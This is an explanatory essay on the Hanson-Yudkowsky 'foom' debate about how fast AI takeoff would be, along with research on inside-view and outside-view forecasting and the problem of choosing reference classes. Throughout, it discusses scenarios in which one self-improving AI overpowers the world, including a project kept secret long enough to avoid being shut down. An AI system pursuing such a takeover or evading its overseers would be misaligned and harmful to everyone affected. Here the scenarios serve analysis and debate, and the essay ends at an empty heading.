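# Reference Classes and Causal Models in Forecasting AI Takeoff

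## The 2008 debate over how fast AI would take off

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long it would last and how many companies, countries or machines would share in it. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over both questions on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they wrote together. Their main subject was "foom", a very fast and local takeoff in which one AI improves itself until it can overpower the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought foom was a serious prospect, while Hanson thought it very unlikely. After several weeks neither had moved the other much, and they had found a more basic disagreement about how to forecast an event that has no close precedent.

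### The participants and the exchange

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). At the time, Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had trained in physics and philosophy and worked for nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at MIRI, where he worked on what he called Friendly AI, the problem of building a machine whose values would stay good for humanity however powerful it became.

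Yudkowsky credited the idea he was defending, an "intelligence explosion," to I. J. Good, who had suggested that a smart mind could make itself smarter and then use the gain to do so again. Yudkowsky (2013) dates Good's paper to 1965 in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report that the book reprints.

Hanson opened the debate on June 20, 2008, with a forecast based on past jumps in economic growth. Yudkowsky answered on June 23 with a sketch of his own theory, which he described as a down payment on a fuller account. Hanson replied the same day. Both were about to travel, and they paused the debate until the autumn.

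Hanson opened the main round on November 12 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep its best improvements to itself until its costs are low enough that it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The next day he offered a real case, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had also wanted to use tools to improve other tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and it never came close to displacing anyone. Hanson asked why a small group of AI minds should do better. Yudkowsky found the comparison of Engelbart's mouse to a self-improving AI "flabbergasting", and decided that he and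 Hanson must be thinking about the problem in completely different ways.

Posts followed almost daily into the middle of December, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The format suited the two men badly. Yudkowsky preferred to lay out his view in order, settling each possible disagreement before moving to the next, while Hanson kept asking him to state the key argument so he could attack it. Hanson eventually gave up waiting and summarized Yudkowsky's case himself. By December 7 Hanson was trying to wrap up, complaining that the discussion had taken more time than he had, and a day later Yudkowsky wrote that he felt burned too. Yudkowsky did not publish a plain list of his positions until December 11, and he left out the reasons for them.

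Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, live, in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital according to Dai and Crowley's encyclopedia entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. According to a post by Hanson quoted in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. The 2013 book collects the blog posts with the authors' comments, a transcript of the live debate, a summary by Kaj Sotala and Yudkowsky's technical report.

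### Two pictures of takeoff

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with an AI that researchers have programmed by hand. Humans can improve their tools and methods, but so far they cannot rewrite the brain that does the improving. An AI could rewrite its own code, and each improvement could make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky allowed that it might take some years to bring an AI to the point where this process sustains itself. After that, he expected its abilities to rise steeply, close to the limits of its hardware. It would need little from outside beyond a small group of programmers to teach it at first and a large pool of electronic data later. One project could therefore far surpass all the others, and its AI's values would then determine what happened to the rest of the world. This is why Yudkowsky cared so much about getting those values right beforehand. He thought researchers with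 shallow insight would, by default, build an AI whose values drifted as it changed itself and then became permanently fixed.

Hanson pictured a whole economy of machine minds growing together. He worked this out for the case he said he understood best, whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a particular human brain and simulate it on a computer. Such a simulation is called an "em", though in 2008 Hanson also wrote "bot". He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Information would leak between them, and he did not expect the leading project to get much more than a year ahead. A few key insights would bring large savings, but most of the gains would come from many small improvements. Firms would sell ems as workers as soon as they cost less than human wages, and the ems would speed up the whole economy, including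 the work of making better ems. The leader might earn trillions, and its home country might even dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but Hanson did not expect anyone to take over the world. He thought much the same of hand-built AI, provided that developers shared standards and that most progress came from accumulating content. The AI sector might then grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead of the others.

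Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected an upheaval, so their dispute was not between a fast takeoff and a slow one. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) described history as a series of economic eras with abrupt transitions between them. Each era (foraging, then farming, then industry) is a growth mode, a long period with its own steady rate of growth. Hanson thought machine intelligence could bring the next one, and he forecast that after a transition of a few years at most, the world economy would double every week to month. When Hanson described Yudkowsky's view as a matter of weeks, Yudkowsky replied that his argument would still hold if the foom lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly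 unheard-of".

Hanson's and Yudkowsky's ranges of speed are fairly close, at least at the edges, but Hanson was forecasting the growth of the world economy and Yudkowsky the growth of one system inside it. Hanson wrote on December 7 that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

Shulman's comments during the debate make it clearer that one can agree with Hanson that ems will come first and with Yudkowsky that one actor will end up in control. Shulman accepted ems for the sake of argument and described how they could still lead to a single dominant power. In his scenario, a government scans a few experts chosen for both loyalty and skill, and tests the copies exhaustively. It then runs vast numbers of them at high speed, restoring them from saved versions whenever their values begin to drift. Hanson thought this was unlikely for projects that mainly sought profit, which would choose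 people to scan for their sanity and earning power. He expected copies of such people to fall out with one another, much as twins and ideologues do.

### What they agreed on, and the gap that remained

On November 18 Hanson (2008), in *Setting The Stage*, tried to pin the disagreement down. He began with seven points on which he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree:

1. Machine intelligence would have an impact, and carry a risk, with almost no precedent, and it deserved thought already.
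2. People could build it directly, with a few big insights and lots of little ones, or they could emulate human brains.
3. It would probably arrive within a century, although progress up to then did not strongly point to the next few decades.
4. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.
5. Mathematics and deep insights, especially from probability, can be powerful compared with fitting trends and drawing crude analogies.
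6. Long-term historical trends give some indication of what is coming, but not a strong one.
7. Some people should be thinking about how to make machine intelligence "friendly".

Hanson wrote the list, and in his reply in the book Yudkowsky objected only that Hanson had given him too much credit for an idea that belonged to Good. The fifth and sixth points matter most for what came later. Hanson, who relied on historical trends, granted that they were weak evidence and that deep theory could sometimes do better. By Hanson's account, Yudkowsky granted that trends were worth something. Each man's arguments sometimes seem to be aimed at a cruder position than the other held.

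Hanson then named two disagreements. In the smaller one, he thought emulation would probably succeed before direct coding, and Yudkowsky thought the reverse. The larger one was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

The second number, "over 10%", is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's belief, and it gives only a lower limit. In a comment beneath the original post, a reader attributes to Yudkowsky a figure above 70% for an "AI foom" event. That figure is also second-hand, and the event may not be quite the one Hanson had in mind. But it is consistent with "over 10%", so the true gap between the two men may have been a good deal wider than the pair of numbers people usually take from the debate.

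The gap between the two positions is clearer in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 10% is odds of 1 to 9, which is eleven times as high. At 70% the odds are 7 to 3, or 231 times as high as at Hanson's ceiling of 1%. To move from Hanson's position to his opponent's, a neutral observer would need evidence at least eleven times more likely to appear if foom were coming than if it were not.

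Even so, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about what to do than their estimates might suggest. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's working on plans for a single all-powerful AI, and said somebody should do so even if the chance of one was rather small. He objected that if enough people overestimated that chance, the scenario would draw too much attention away from other important ones. A 1% chance of foom would call for only a few specialists, while a 70% chance would make it hard to justify working on much else.

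### Where the gap came from

Hanson and Yudkowsky had read each other for years and agreed on seven points, and both expected to come closer to agreement than they did. They knew a theorem in probability theory by which two ideal reasoners cannot keep disagreeing once each fully knows the other's opinion. Yudkowsky took it seriously enough to treat a lasting disagreement as a sign that at least one of them had gone wrong. This helps explain why they spent so much of a debate about AI discussing the sources of their opinions.

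In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson attributed his disagreement with Yudkowsky to two differences. They relied on different abstractions, meaning descriptions that drop some details of a thing so that it can be compared with others, and they differed in how much each trusted his own analysis. Hanson described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. He took the slow progress of hand-coded AI at face value, along with the opinion of most older AI researchers that success was many decades off. Reasonable projections put emulation two to six decades away, so he guessed that it would come first. He thought a sudden superpower looked pretty unlikely, based mostly on concepts from economists who study growth.

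Hanson thought Yudkowsky was using his own abstractions, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had yet shown to work across many varied cases. He did not say this made them wrong, but he said it was up to Yudkowsky to show how they led to the conclusion that a single AI would suddenly take power.

On December 8, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's models were full of little black boxes, agents much like human beings except that they cost less to make and run. He thought the interesting part of the problem began when someone opened the box and made the mind inside bigger, faster or better designed. He conceded that "unvetted abstractions go kerplooie", but thought a rule against them would exclude the factor most likely to decide the outcome. Economists had developed and tested their concepts on human beings, and he doubted that those tests would hold for other kinds of minds.

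A forecaster can start from how similar cases turned out (the outside view) or from the causes at work in the case at hand (the inside view). The outside view can mislead if the new case only looks like the old ones, and the inside view can mislead if the causal story is mistaken and no past case exists to expose the mistake. Hanson thought a forecaster could use both. In a later comment on the post *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he called the two views a continuum and wrote that the key issue was how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky could have accepted that wording and still disagreed with him about economic growth theory, because they had no shared standard for when a concept drawn from human history is well grounded enough to use on something that is not human.

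## The inside view and the outside view in psychology

Hanson and Yudkowsky took the terms "inside view" and "outside view" from research on how people misjudge their own plans. That research supports the outside view well for some kinds of forecast, but the two men disagreed about whether AI takeoff is one of them.

### Two kinds of information

The distinction comes from *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky separated two types of information that a forecaster may have. Singular information is evidence about the particular case, such as the plot and author of a new novel. Distributional information is knowledge of how similar cases turned out, such as the sales of other novels. Kahneman and Tversky called forecasting from singular information the "internal approach" and forecasting from distributional information the "external approach",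 and later renamed them the inside view and the outside view.

Kahneman and Tversky thought that the internal approach leads people to underestimate how long their projects will take, an error they called the planning fallacy. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each mishap may be unlikely, but many are possible. If a project faces ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Planners who imagine the work step by step tend to overlook this combined risk. They can account for all the hazards, without having to name any, by asking how long such projects usually take.

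Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, extended the point to decisions in general. They wrote that decision makers strongly tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They also thought that the outside view would usually give a more realistic estimate than the inside view if a forecaster applied both with equal skill.

### The curriculum team

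Kahneman's favorite example was his own mistake. In 1976 he was working with a team on a high-school curriculum in judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. In Kahneman and Lovallo's account, the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the team, to think of other teams at the same stage. Fox replied that about 40% of them had never finished. He could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years, or any that had taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

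Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as the rest. The team carried on as if nothing had happened and finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook. Kahneman, in *Beware the 'inside view'*, blames the delay on divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies, which the team could not have foreseen individually. He also calls the accuracy of Fox's forecast a fluke that should not count as evidence for the outside view. He thinks a well-chosen class of cases gives a rough starting point, which forecasters should then adjust for what they know about the particular case.

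### The planning experiments

Better evidence comes from *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), which reports five studies with university students. In the first, 37 students predicted when they would hand in their honors theses. On average they expected to need 34 days and took 55.5, not counting four students who still had not finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could. Students who predicted longer times did generally take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, so their inside views helped predict who would finish sooner, even though most of the dates were too early.

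The second study found the same optimism about everyday tasks. On average, students were 74% certain they would finish their academic projects by the date they predicted, but they finished only 37% of them by then. Telling them that someone would check their accuracy made no difference. In the third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 74% of their thoughts were about the future, nearly all of them plans for getting the work done, and only 7% were about past experience. They blamed more temporary and more specific causes for their own past lateness than for a friend's.

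Buehler and colleagues then tried to correct the error. They gave 123 students a computer assignment due in one or two weeks and had some of them think about similar assignments before predicting when they would finish.

| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average size of error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
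| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and worked out how this one could go the same way | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Remembering the past made little difference unless students had to connect it with their current task. Doing so removed the optimism, but the typical error was as large as before because some students were now too pessimistic. A pure outside view would have missed by more. The students said they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, so they would have predicted about nine days on average, but they actually took less than seven. In the last study, other students predicted when these students would finish and also guessed too late, at 8.5 days on average.

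In other experiments, asking what happened last time predicted the outcome very well. Yudkowsky's *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* describes one in which people planned their Christmas shopping. One group wrote down exactly where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only gave a date, on average four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before, so the people with detailed plans made the worse forecast. He also mentions Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they usually finished.

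### From past cases to a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure that uses both kinds of information:

1. Choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough for a useful comparison.
2. Find out how those cases turned out, including the average and the spread.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the present case.
4. Judge how well estimates of this kind predict outcomes, as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1.
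5. Move the intuitive estimate toward the class average.

The last step uses a formula:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor believes that, given two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough value for ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. The editor should forecast the average if his impressions have no predictive value (ρ = 0), and keep his 12,000 if they predict sales perfectly (ρ = 1). The method therefore weights the details of a case by how well details of that kind have predicted outcomes before. Kahneman and Tversky suggested it as a way to improve practice, and noted that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

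In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, recommends this approach to planners and calls it reference class forecasting. Such projects often finish late and over budget. In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected to finish it in 1963 for $7 million, but a smaller version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Kahneman and Tversky had suggested comparing projects by the percentage they run over budget, since the absolute costs of a tram line and an opera house are very different.

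For example, suppose a city budgets £300 million for a tram line. It looks up ten earlier lines and finds that they ran over budget by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120%. Half of them ran over by 30% or less, so the city needs £390 million for about an even chance of staying within budget. Eight of the ten ran over by 60% or less, so it needs £480 million for an 80% chance. The city's engineers may well think their line is simpler than most. Before the city lowers the figure for that reason, it should check whether past engineers who thought the same had smaller overruns.

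### Yudkowsky's three kinds of problem

In all these examples, a forecaster can consult many similar cases with known outcomes, and in most of the examples people err in a known direction. Yudkowsky accepted the outside view under those conditions. In *Planning Fallacy* he told readers to ask how long similar projects had taken and to ignore whatever seemed special about their own, as long as they were doing something broadly similar. He later compared this to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls.

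Hanson wanted to use the outside view more widely. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, written three years before the debate, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the particular process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Later in the same discussion, Hanson argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. This argument extends the planning research naturally to the question of when AI will arrive. It is a weaker guide to what happens afterwards, because studies of people missing their own deadlines provide very little evidence about whether one AI project could outgrow all the others.

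Yudkowsky answered Hanson's June 2008 forecast with a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato's *Phaedo* argues that death is the opposite of life, as sleep is of waking. Since waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, it concludes that the living must come from the dead, so our souls must exist in the house of Hades. In the parable, Yudkowsky imagined a Plato who knew the research on the outside view and used it to defend this argument. The fact that sleep is very well documented does not make it a good guide to death.

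Yudkowsky set out his own rule that November in *The Weak Inside View* (2008), where he divided forecasting problems into three kinds:

- **Problems with precisely predictable parts.** Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone has launched one. Yudkowsky called this the strong inside view.
- **Problems from a barrel of causally similar ones.** Here people are too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common, so the outside view does better.
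- **New things under the sun.** The context has changed greatly and so have the underlying causes, so the outside view fails too. The best available method is the weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

In Yudkowsky's example of a weak inside view, minds that are better designed and run a million times faster take over the work of computer engineers. He was confident that technology would then advance faster, but he would not say how much faster or whether growth would still be exponential. He thought it risky to extend a trend after its causes had changed, and he developed this rule into a wider criticism of Hanson's comparisons.

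### Who decides that a case is new?

People who plan badly also believe that their case is different. Kahneman and Tversky observed that a problem seems more unique to people who know it in detail or are deeply involved in it, and AI researchers meet both conditions. In Buehler and colleagues' fourth study, the students who finished late attributed the delay to causes that were unlikely to recur. So a forecaster's feeling that a case is new is poor evidence that the outside view no longer works.

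Kahneman and Tversky called some problems "essentially unique" because the forecaster has little or no relevant distributional information. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia. They thought experts had to rely on singular information for such problems, but they also suggested ways to rephrase some hard questions so that past cases could help.

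Yudkowsky's criterion requires a change in the causes that produced the earlier outcomes, not just a feeling of novelty. Kahneman's team could truthfully have said that its textbook was unusual, but illness and bureaucracy can delay unusual textbooks too. Replacing human engineers with much faster minds, however, would change a cause that has driven technological progress all along. An AI project could therefore run years late, like most big projects, and still have effects unlike those of any project before it.

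A forecaster needs a theory of the causes to decide whether they have changed, and that theory is itself an inside view that may be wrong. Yudkowsky tried to reduce this risk by allowing only vague conclusions with lopsided support, but he gave no measure of lopsidedness, and people are bad at judging it. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer, the answer typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters do much better because they soon find out whether they were right, but nobody can practice this way on the arrival of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky also wondered how often the weak inside view had beaten simple extrapolation when the two conflicted, and could not think of a historical case.

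Refusing to consider exceptions also has a drawback. Kahneman and Tversky admitted that their procedure is very unlikely to predict an outcome beyond anything seen before, but argued that a forecaster who tries to catch a few such outcomes will wrongly predict many others. This is a good answer for a publisher with hundreds of manuscripts, but it is less reassuring when the forecast concerns a single event and a miss could be catastrophic.

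In a passage from his June post that Yudkowsky quotes, Hanson wrote that excess inside viewing usually continues even after people hear that the outside view works better. He thought people liked to show off inside knowledge, and he predicted that they would make excuses for treating the next jump in growth as an exception, as investors had for internet companies. The experiments support his claim that inside viewing persists. Students who had just recalled their past assignments were still too optimistic, and so was Kahneman's team after hearing from Fox. In *People can take the outside view*, Kelly and Simmons (2015) likewise concluded that people are able to take this view but do not want to use it. None of this shows that people persist because they like to show off, and someone whose case really was an exception would also resist the warning.

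Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was discrediting causal arguments before anyone had made them. Hanson called this unfair, since he had kept answering such arguments long after the June post. He was also unsure of his own extrapolation. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

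## How the choice of comparison cases decides the forecast

Anyone who takes the outside view has to decide which past cases to compare the new one with. Hanson compared AI with farming and industry. Others have compared it with the origin of life, a 1960s computer laboratory and religious prophecy, and each comparison leads to a different forecast. Philosophers noticed the same problem in ordinary statistics long before it arose in AI forecasting.

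### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn observed in 1866 that a single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An outcome can be common in one class and rare in another, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within a year. If 15 in 1,000 smokers her age die each year but only 3 in 1,000 marathon runners do, the insurer has two correct frequencies and no obvious way to choose between them.

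The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Here that is women of 60 who smoke and run marathons. If the insurer knows of too few such women, Reichenbach thought no formal rule could settle which class to use, and the insurer would have to collect more data on people who do both. This approach only works up to a point, because with enough details the class shrinks to the woman herself.

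Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that every major account of probability faces some version of the problem, including accounts that do not define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. It makes sense to ask for the chance of death *given* that someone smokes, but the problem arises when we ask for a person's chance of death without specifying a condition.

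When two reference classes give different figures for the same people, insurers can check which figure came closer to what happened, because they make the same kind of forecast thousands of times. Nobody can do this for the first self-improving AI, because there are no earlier cases to check.

### Jumps in growth

Hanson's reference class consists of sudden, lasting jumps in the rate of growth. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) he counted perhaps four: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He looked at how much faster each era grew than the one before it and assumed that the next jump would be similar in size.

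The method comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which he fitted two formulas to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The first adds four economies, each growing at its own steady rate. The second combines three and lets a new economy replace the old one abruptly or blend with it slowly. Both fit the data well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they give different forecasts.

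| | Four economies added | Three economies blended |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting doubled every | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming doubled every | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed mode doubled every | 58 years | (none) |
| Industry doubles every | 15 years | 6.3 years |
| Next mode would double every | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks |

Each figure in the bottom row assumes that the next jump will match an earlier one. The first formula needs an extra mode to describe how slowly the Industrial Revolution took hold, and Hanson found this mode hard to interpret. It splits one big jump into two smaller ones, and if the next jump is like either of them, the economy will then take a year or more to double. Hanson preferred the second formula, but in the abstract of another version of the paper he wrote only that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time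 of days.

Robin Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article uses a simpler calculation than his earlier paper. Farming economies grew about 250 times as fast as hunting economies, and industrial economies about 60 times as fast as farming economies. Hanson applied these ratios to an economy that was doubling about every 15 years and concluded that it would soon double every week to month. But dividing 15 years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing it by 60 gives three months. The published range is closer to the result of using the industrial doubling time in the earlier paper, which was 6.3 years.

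Hanson estimated the date of the next jump by counting how many times the economy doubled in each era. It doubled nine times in the hunting era and seven times in the farming era, and it had already doubled ten times in the industrial era, so a jump seemed overdue. If he instead used the 16 doublings in animal brain size as the comparison, the jump would come by about 2075.

Other people have drawn different conclusions from the same history. David Roodman, an economist at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also described his forecast as an outside view. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, modeled growth as speeding up continuously instead of in steps. Leaving out random shocks and depreciation, his equation is:

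growth rate = s × (world output)^B

Growth is steady if B is zero, but if B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. His median date for infinite output is 2047. He read this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks, not as a literal prediction. He thought the economy could either grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse.

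Neither model has a good record so far. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted that population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. That required population growth to keep speeding up, but by 2020 it had slowed to about 1% a year. Hanson's best curve of this type reached infinity in 2004. His preferred formula implied that growth in world output would gradually speed up toward a doubling every 6.3 years, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

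Hanson's forecast of who gains from a jump is the part that matters most to his dispute with Yudkowsky. *Outside View of Singularity* argued that the advantage of going first had shrunk with each jump. Innovators had become better at sharing information, so others could copy them instead of being displaced. Economies had also become more interdependent. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Hanson concluded that the next jump would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". A commenter replied that farmers and factory owners found it hard to hide their methods, whereas an AI company can keep its code on its own server. If so, the trend might reverse at the jump Hanson was trying to forecast.

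### The origin of life and of human minds

Yudkowsky did not want to forecast from a reference class, but in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he said that if he had to, he would put self-improving AI among huge changes in how the world produces well-designed things. He counted two earlier changes of this kind, the start of life and the time when human designers began to do what only evolution had done before.

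In a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky explained why the first self-copying molecule mattered so much. Before life, a star that burned longer or brighter did not make the next star any better. The first molecule that copied itself did so with errors, and some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves. These became more common and produced new errors in turn, so for the first time each success became the starting point for further search. He thought nobody could have predicted this by extending earlier trends, although he doubted he would have foreseen its consequences himself.

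This class gives no doubling time or date. It has only two cases, which could hardly support much more than the one lesson Yudkowsky drew from them, that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look "pathetically overconservative".

Hanson and Yudkowsky both included the arrival of humans in their reference classes. Hanson grouped it with farming and industry, as an early point in a trend toward wider sharing. Yudkowsky grouped it with the origin of life, where one winner took everything. Hanson agreed that life had one winner, noting that our form of life seems to have wiped out all trace of any other. They could therefore agree on what had happened in each case and still disagree about which cases AI would resemble.

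### Teams that improve their own tools

Hanson's parable of UberTool, a company that plans to dominate the world with tools that improve one another, suggests a third class: loops in which people use tools to make better tools. Such loops are common, but Hanson wrote that they usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had noticeably changed the growth of the world economy. He could not think of any small team that had suddenly become powerful this way.

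Hanson used Douglas Engelbart's laboratory as a test case because it had so much in its favor. Engelbart understood early that computers would be unusually good at improving one another, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson doubted that it would have helped much even if Engelbart had traveled forward in time to see modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

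Yudkowsky answered in *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* that Engelbart's tools did little to improve the process that produced them. A better mouse, for example, did little to help anyone invent the next one. Similarly, a writer might expect a word processor to make her 20% more productive when she has overestimated tenfold how much of her work is struggling with the typewriter. Her real gain would be 2%, because most of her work is coming up with good sentences, which the word processor can't help with.

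He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each reaction sets off k more. If k is below 1, the chain dies out. A 50% gain in productivity might lead to a further 10% and then 1%, making a team about 67% more productive than when it started. That is too little to compete with an outside world that has a thousand times as many brains. The team also gets most of its technology from that world. If it makes only 1% of the progress it relies on, a 50% improvement in its own work adds just 0.5% to its overall speed.

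Yudkowsky thought an UberTool that was itself a mind would be different, because it could take over more and more of the work that outsiders do. This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, although Yudkowsky produced it long afterwards. It also suggests measuring how much of the work behind an AI project's progress the AI can do itself. Hanson was not persuaded, writing that he did not see why AIs should build up a greater advantage than human teams with tools.

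### Beliefs in a new world

The fourth class comes from taw, a blogger on the forum *Less Wrong*. He grouped the expectation of an AI-driven "singularity" with beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil. He argued that such beliefs had never come true, so readers should give this one a very low probability. Yudkowsky replied that the belief that the future will be just like the past had also never been right.

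Taw's class is somewhat useful as a warning. People are drawn to stories about the end of the old order, so a forecast that resembles one deserves extra suspicion. But taw grouped beliefs by what they promised and ignored why people held them, so a prophet's vision counts the same as an engineer's calculation. The zero success rate is also doubtful, since farming and industry did create new worlds, whether or not anyone foresaw them.

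Even if something had never happened in any comparable case, the chance of it happening next time would not be zero. One standard rule puts the chance of success after n failures at 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after a hundred. *Forecasting Transformative AI* summarizes a report that uses a more careful version of taw's reasoning. The report considers only three kinds of information: how long people have been trying to build AI that would transform the world, how much they have invested, and that they have not yet succeeded. Its central estimates of the chance that they will succeed are 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

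### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's class with its own, and neither has a rule for deciding which class is right. He noted in his 2010 post that the right class becomes obvious only after the event. If one AI takes over, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like agriculture, and if nothing happens, they will compare the excitement to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

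Yudkowsky thought that Hanson and taw were borrowing authority from the research on planning. Those studies drew on many similar cases, while Hanson had a handful of dates spread over hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky found the extrapolation interesting, but asked how anyone knew to stop there and ignore arguments about how a self-improving AI would work, when the only evidence for stopping came from things like homework. He called "Outside view!" a conversation-halter, an argument that tries to end a discussion before the evidence justifies it.

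Hanson did not think this description fit him. In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), he had already written that his was not the only outside view or necessarily the best, and that inside and outside views are typically about equally valuable. He granted that outside views become less useful when people are unsure which cases to include, but added that uncertainty weakens inside views too. In his reply to the 2010 post, he wrote that the two views form a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features that many people have found useful and inside views on hidden features and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky asked whether Hanson thought he won outright whenever his features were closer to the surface.

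In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained that everyone had a favorite reference class, and that Hanson's "one true analogy" was to the farming and industrial revolutions. Hanson replied in *Foom Debate, Again* (2013) that he knew of no hidden law making the next jump resemble earlier ones, but that the earlier ones supplied a "useful if weak" prior, a starting estimate to adjust using other evidence. He argued that such jumps are very rare, that the gains have become more equal each time, and that better ways of sharing innovations seem to have been the main cause. Dozens of other factors had come and gone over the last few million years without causing a jump. AIs' ability to redesign themselves would be one more new factor, so he thought it unlikely to cause foom unless there was a special reason to expect it.

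This is a reasonable use of three cases, but it cannot justify Hanson's confidence. He put the chance of foom below 1%, and the chance that his series would fail at between a quarter and a half. If the series has a one-quarter chance of failing, foom must have less than a 4% chance in the futures where it fails, or the total would exceed 1%. If the chance of failure is one half, the limit is 2%. The series is not evidence about what happens once it has failed, so he needed other evidence to think foom so unlikely in those futures.

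Hanson also used more than one reference class. According to a summary by AI Impacts, he later thought that AI was at least a century away, partly because the current AI boom seemed no different from earlier ones. Growth could still jump by 2075 if something else, such as brain emulation, caused it. But someone forecasting only when an upheaval will come, and not its cause, would arrive at a much later date by using past AI booms than by using past jumps in growth.

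### Should people stop saying "outside view"?

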